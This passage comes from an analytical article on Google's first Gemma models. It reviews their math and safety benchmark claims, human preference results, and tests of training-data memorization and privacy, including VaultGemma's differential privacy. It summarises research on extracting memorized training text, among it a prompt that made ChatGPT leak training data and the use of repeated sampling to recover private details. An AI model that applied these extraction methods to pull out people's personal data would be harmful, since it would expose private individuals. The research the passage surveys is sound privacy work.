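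Those are averages over many models, so they may not apply to Gemma and Mistral. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models with a known number of training tokens, which should exclude Mistral 7B. On GSM1k, however, math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl, a version of Mistral 7B with extra mathematics training, solved 75.4% of the new problems, far more than Gemma 7B. Gemma's lead in mathematics therefore probably reflects how much mathematics training each model had received, and a developer could overcome it by fine-tuning Mistral.

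Gemma's lead also did not extend to the instruction-tuned models of February 2024. On the new problems with the standard prompt, Gemma 7B IT scored 30.2%, more than 17 points below its pretrained version, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 41.9%. The test may have understated Gemma 7B IT's ability, since the scoring software rejected correct answers in an unexpected format and the sample prompt lacks Gemma's turn markers. But people who chose the tuned model for Gemma's mathematics scores would have been relying on the pretrained model's results.

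### Human preferences

To test the tuned models, Google had human raters compare their answers with those of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. About 1,000 prompts tested how well the models followed instructions, including in creative writing and coding, and about 400 tested basic safety. The win rate counts each tie as half a win. On instructions, Gemma 1.0 7B won 42.5% of comparisons, tied 18.4% and lost 39.1%, which gives:

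42.5 + 18.4 / 2 = 51.7%

| Model | Win rate, instructions | Win rate, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 51.7% | 58% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% | 63.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 51.7% result runs from 49.6% to 53.8%. It includes 50%, so Google had no clear evidence that raters preferred the February model's answers to Mistral's. The same model did lead Mistral's on safety, where the interval of 55.9% to 60.1% is entirely above 50%.

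These intervals may be too narrow. With one rating for each of 400 prompts, the margin on the safety result would be about 4 points either way, not 2.1. Google presumably collected several ratings per prompt and treated them as independent, although people who see the same two answers will often agree. A margin of 4 points would still leave Gemma ahead on safety.

Gemma 1.1 7B was clearly ahead on both measures. Its win rate on instruction following was 9.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Google had changed only the tuning, so benchmarks of the pretrained model could not have predicted the improvement.

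A win rate against one rival doesn't show how good the answers were. In tests for *Gemma 2*, raters found that Gemma 1.1 7B followed every instruction on only 24.3% of the prompts. Gemma 1.1 7B's safety win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 42.8%. In conversations averaging 8.4 user turns, raters gave it 3.32 out of 5 for satisfaction. Google designed and ran all these studies. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, would be a better outside check, but the Arena ratings in *Gemma 2* cover neither the first Gemma models nor Mistral 7B.

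### Safety benchmarks

The *Gemma* report claims in its conclusion that its models "outperform competitors on 6 standard safety benchmarks". The table behind this claim has ten rows, and for most of them it doesn't indicate whether a high score is good. The comparisons below infer this from what each benchmark measures.

| Benchmark | Better | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Gemma 1.0 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
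|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | lower | 8.44 | 7.90 | 8.04 |
| ToxiGen | lower | 61.77 | 39.59 | 38.75 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | higher | 97.53 | 92.54 | 86.06 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | higher | 84.45 | 71.99 | 85.08 |
| Winogender | higher | 64.3 | 54.17 | 57.64 |
| WinoBias 1_2 | higher | 65.72 | 59.09 | 59.22 |
| WinoBias 2_2 | higher | 84.53 | 92.23 | 89.2 |
| TruthfulQA | higher | 48.54 | 44.84 | 45.34 |
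| CrowS-Pairs | unclear | 32.76 | 51.33 | 49.67 |
| BOLD | unclear | 46.0 | 49.08 | 45.2 |

RealToxicity and ToxiGen measure how toxic the model's text is. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, both when the text does not contain the answer and when it does. Winogender and WinoBias test whether gender stereotypes lead the model to misidentify whom a pronoun refers to. The CrowS-Pairs score is normally the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, so 50 is ideal, but Google does not explain how it scored the test. Google also gives no metric for BOLD, which it left out of the corresponding table for Gemma 2.

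Gemma 1.0 7B beats Mistral on three rows and loses on five. Even if both unclear rows counted as wins, it would have five, not six. Gemma 1.1 7B, the April model, has four clear wins and reaches six only if lower is better on BOLD and Google counts its CrowS-Pairs score as the better one. The claim is therefore defensible for Gemma 1.1 at best.

Google changed some of Mistral's scores between versions of the report and swapped the two Gemma 1.0 scores on TruthfulQA. Version 1 lists 44.84 for the 2B model and 31.81 for the 7B model. Version 4 reverses them, presumably as a correction, but Google's model card still has the original order. Mistral's current TruthfulQA score of 48.54 is higher than both.

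The model card gives no scores for the most serious risks. It lists tests for "dangerous capabilities", such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and describes the results as within acceptable thresholds for internal policies, without giving the thresholds. The nearest published figures are for hacking, from the tests for *Gemma 2*. CodeGemma 7B, a programming model from the first generation, solved 12 of 76 challenges in a public set and none of the 13 in Google's own set.

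### Comparison with later models

Gemma 7B's scores were soon out of date. In the summer of 2024, Gemma 2 9B beat it on 16 of the 17 tests in Google's comparison, scoring 71.3 on MMLU, 68.6 on GSM8K and 36.6 on MATH. By June 2024, the best models of any size already scored over 95% on GSM8K, according to Zhang and colleagues. They promised to release their new questions by June 2025 because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to distinguish between new models. Google's current open models, the Gemma 4 family, are two generations newer than Gemma 2.

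## How much training text the models memorized

Google also tested how often the pretrained Gemma models reproduce their training text word for word. Some memorization is harmless or even useful, as when a model recites a famous poem. But text collected from the web can include private details and copyrighted works. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out that people can sometimes extract both from a model's outputs. Memorization may also mean that a model has learned particular texts instead of general patterns.

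The risk is greater with open weights, because anyone who downloads Gemma can query it as often as they like.

Whether the weights themselves contain a copy of the text may also matter for copyright, because publishing weights that contain a copy of a book might count as distributing the book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that when someone extracts a long and unique passage, "the only possible explanation is that the model has somewhere internally stored" it. Google avoids this description. In *VaultGemma*, a report on a later Gemma model, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) write that a model memorizes "attributes of its training data", from which it can sometimes generate that data. Memorization tests can't settle whether the weights contain a copy, because both descriptions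 fit the same results.

### How the test works

Google sampled 10,000 documents from each corpus in Gemma's training data. It prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, about 37 English words, and had it generate the next 50. If all 50 matched the original, Google counted the text as exactly memorized. Researchers call this discoverable memorization because the tester needs the training text to find it.

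A match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared an older training dataset with news articles written after it was assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. A match can still be trivial, like the copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries they extracted from models.

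Google also counted approximate matches, in which the output is within a 10% edit distance of the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Take an invented continuation of 20 words, with each word counted as one token:

- Original: The ferry leaves the old harbour at nine each morning and returns before dark, except on Sundays, when it rests.
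- Output: The ferry leaves the old harbour at ten every morning and returns before dark, except on Sundays, when it rests.

The output has two substitutions in 20 words, which is exactly the 10% limit, so it counts as an approximate match but not an exact one. A third change, such as "dusk" for "dark", would exceed the limit. For 50 tokens the limit is five edits, if Google counted in tokens. According to the *Gemma* report, the approximate test is meant to capture "potential paraphrased memorizations". The test is better at finding copies with small differences in spelling, punctuation or wording, because a real paraphrase would usually change far more than a tenth of the words.

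### What Google found

Google compared Gemma with the closest-sized versions of PaLM and PaLM 2, two of its earlier model families. It first used a method designed for comparing PaLM with PaLM 2, which tests models on text from the training data those two share. This gave Gemma a misleadingly low memorization rate, much lower than those of the PaLM models, because Gemma's training data had little overlap with PaLM's. A model can't memorize text it wasn't trained on, so if only a tenth of the test documents had been in Gemma's training data, a true memorization rate of 1% would have shown up as about 0.1%.

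Google therefore also estimated "total memorization" across Gemma's whole pretraining dataset, and considered this estimate more reliable. By this measure, Gemma memorized training text at a rate comparable to PaLM's. The models were trained on different data, so the similar rates don't show that they would memorize the same text at the same rate.

The *Gemma* report shows memorization rates in bar charts and doesn't give the numbers in the text. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), puts PaLM's rate at about 1% with prompts of about 50 tokens. If Gemma's rate was comparable, it was perhaps also around 1%, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because PaLM came in several sizes and larger models memorize more.

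Gemma 7B could have been expected to memorize text at a fairly high rate, because Google trained it on about 35 times the compute-optimal amount of text, and Nasr and colleagues found that model families trained on more than that amount leak more of their training text. After testing Gemma 2, Google noted that both generations memorized more from code, wiki and science sources than from others. These sources contain a lot of repeated text, such as software licences and references, which probably explains part of the difference.

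Approximate matching found roughly 50% more memorized text than exact matching, and the increase was nearly the same across parts of the dataset.

### Personal data

Google had filtered some personal information out of the training text. To check whether the models had still memorized any, it ran their memorized outputs through Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, a tool that looks for names, email addresses and many other kinds of personal data. The tool assigns three levels of severity. Google called the highest "sensitive" and the other two "personal". It found some personal data in the memorized outputs but no sensitive data.

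Google thinks the reported amount of personal data is an overestimate, because the tool matches patterns regardless of context. For example, it could flag the name of a fictional character or a company's public support address. But if the training-data filter relied on similar patterns, the tool would also tend to miss any private details that the filter missed.

The absence of sensitive data is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that a share *r* of the documents in a corpus would produce an output that is both memorized and sensitive. The probability of finding none in *N* random documents is (1 − *r*)^*N*. The largest *r* that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is:

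r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

With 10,000 documents, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%, or up to 300,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Google tested 10,000 documents from each corpus but does not say how many corpora there were. If there were ten of equal size, the bound for the whole dataset would be 0.003%, but the bound for any one corpus would still be 0.03%. The higher bound matters if sensitive data is concentrated in one kind of source, such as forum posts.

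The bound is much looser as a share of memorized text. If the models memorized 1% of the documents, a sample of 10,000 would give only 100 memorized outputs. Finding nothing sensitive in those 100 is compatible with up to 3% of memorized text being sensitive.

The test also checked only one passage in each document, the one directly after the first 50 tokens, so it would miss a phone number at the end of a long email. When Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, one of their examples was an email signature with a person's contact details.

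### Is discoverable memorization an upper bound?

The *Gemma* report, citing Nasr and colleagues, describes discoverable memorization as a "reasonable upper-bound" on how much a model has memorized. The idea is that a real attacker usually doesn't have the training data, so a tester who can prompt the model with the true beginning of each text should find more memorized text. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls the measure a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover.

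Nasr and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. They took training sequences that earlier researchers had tested for discoverable memorization. They then prompted the model with short random snippets from Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens and checked which of the sequences appeared.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 |
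| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The discoverable total, 5,010, is about twice the extracted total, 2,417, so the measure worked as an upper bound on the amount of text extracted. Nasr and colleagues call it "reasonably tight". But it missed 618 of the extracted sequences, which is about a quarter of them and 11% of all the memorized sequences found by either method. If someone's private data is among those 618, it can be extracted even though the total is below the bound.

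Nasr and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these tests usually generate text. Testers mostly use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Google does not specify its method for Gemma, but it was presumably greedy too. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how greedy decoding can miss memorized text.

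In their example, they gave Pythia 12B, another open model, 50 tokens from its training data. For each of the next 36 tokens, the model rated the correct token most likely. At the 37th, it rated the correct token second most likely. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the output diverged from the original there, and the test would count this text as not memorized. But software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampled this way, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens in a single attempt.

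If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a *p* = 16.2% chance of extracting the text, the chance that at least one of *n* = 10 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.838^10, or about 83%. After 27 attempts it is over 99%. An attacker may not know which attempt succeeded, but can sometimes check the results elsewhere, for instance by trying a credit card number.

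Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 examples from a collection of the energy company Enron's emails with greedy decoding, and a maximum of 9.04% with repeated sampling. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. To check that the extra matches weren't lucky guesses, Hayes and colleagues also tested the 2.8B model on emails it had not seen in training. It reproduced almost none of them, even with tens of thousands of attempts per email.

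Greedy decoding can also overestimate the risk, because a user who makes only a few attempts may extract less than the greedy rate suggests. A company can therefore reduce leaks by limiting requests. Such limits don't help once people have downloaded the weights, so the underestimate matters more for Gemma.

The choice of method can change which model appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher memorization rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but a lower rate with repeated sampling. Google's finding that Gemma and PaLM memorize at comparable rates might not hold under sampling. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama models, so their percentages don't apply directly to Gemma, but the problem comes from the method and should affect any model.

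Google tested only the pretrained models. Tuning a model for dialogue can hide memorized text without removing it. ChatGPT seemed to leak very little training text until Nasr and colleagues found a kind of prompt that made it depart from its usual style and output such text 150 times as often. They extracted over 10,000 examples for about $200. An attacker wouldn't need such a prompt with Gemma, because the pretrained weights are public.

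Outsiders cannot repeat Google's test without the training data, but they can generate a lot of text with a model and look for matches in large public collections of web text. When Nasr and colleagues did this, 0.515% of the tokens generated by Mistral 7B belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.294% for the first Llama 7B. These rates are shares of generated tokens, so they aren't comparable with Google's rate for Gemma, which is a share of training documents.

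### Near copies and whole books

More recent work combines repeated sampling with approximate matching. This is hard to compute, because a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants with just two substitutions. Cooper and colleagues avoid checking them all by following only the most probable continuations and adding up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This sum is a lower bound on the chance of the model generating a near copy. They count a passage as extractable if this chance is at least 0.1%.

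They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family. These are the results for the version with 32 billion parameters:

| Share of passages extracted | Exact copy | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test finds less than a quarter of the memorized text that the broadest one does. If Google used greedy decoding, its two measures for Gemma correspond to the top row. Switching from exact to approximate matching increases the amount found by more here than the 50% Google reported for Gemma, so the ratios vary between models and datasets.

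A dataset-wide average can also hide heavy memorization of particular works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* illustrates its method with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, and finds that, of the Llama 1 models shown, the 30-billion-parameter version is the most likely to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on the whole novel. Counting near copies, they could extract 240 passages from the 7B model, 535 from the 13B model and 4,324 from the 70B model. Their percentages imply that this is about 2% of the passages tested for the 7B model, which is the closest in size to Gemma 7B, and about 39% for the 70B model.

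Well-known books often appear in training data many times, in full or in quotations, so Gemma may have memorized some of them much more thoroughly than its average rate suggests. Google tested random documents and reported no results for individual works.

### Later Gemma models

Google also tested later Gemma generations with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, so their results are roughly comparable with those for the first.

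| Model | Exact memorization | Effect of approximate matching | Personal data in memorized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | well above Gemma 2 | about 1.5 times the exact rate | none "sensitive", some "personal" |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | below 0.1% | little or no increase for some sources | none of high severity, very little of lower severity |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | much lower than earlier models | about 24 times the exact rate | none detected |
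| VaultGemma (2025) | none detected | none detected | no separate result |

Gemma 2 memorized much less than Gemma 1, even when near copies are counted for Gemma 2 and only exact copies for Gemma 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline across generations to changes in architecture and training, but do not identify which changes mattered.

Exact matching alone would greatly understate how much text Gemma 3 memorized, since most of that text consists of near copies. A model that changes a few words in a private letter or a song lyric has still reproduced most of it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar shift towards near copies in Google's commercial models, with a ratio of approximate to exact memorization of 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5.

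Google reports that 0.00026% of Gemma 2's memorized data, or about one case in 385,000, contains lower-severity personal information. The percentage probably refers to all the text tested, not just the memorized part. With a memorization rate below 0.1%, finding even one such case would typically take over 385 million test passages, and Google used about a million for VaultGemma.

VaultGemma is a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained on Gemma 2's data with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. At each step, the training software calculates how each example would change the parameters, scales down any change above a set size and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee compares training with and without a given example. For any possible outcome:

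P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is 2 and δ is about 1 in 9 billion. Including one example in the training data can therefore make an outcome, such as a model that recites someone's address, at most about 7.4 times as probable, plus a negligible amount.

Each example in this guarantee is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the factor rises to e^14, or about 1.2 million, which gives no practical protection. The same problem arises when many different documents contain the same private fact.

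Sinha and colleagues detected no exact or approximate memorization in about a million samples. By the same calculation as before, the true rate under this test is probably below 0.0003%. This is much stronger evidence than Google had for the absence of sensitive data in Gemma 1's outputs, and a mathematical guarantee also covers text that appears only once in the training data.

The protection required a lot of computation and lowered the model's scores. Judging by its batch size and number of steps, VaultGemma trained on about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual estimate, that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, as much as Google used for Gemma 7B. Yet VaultGemma scores 11.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Its results are closer to those of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

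*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in longer answers, using FactScore, which measures the share of a text's claims supported by a reference source. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B 50.4%. The two models also differ in architecture and training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. But some loss is to be expected, because a rare fact may appear in only one or two training documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from them.

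The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes no memorization test. It mentions only that Google filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation.
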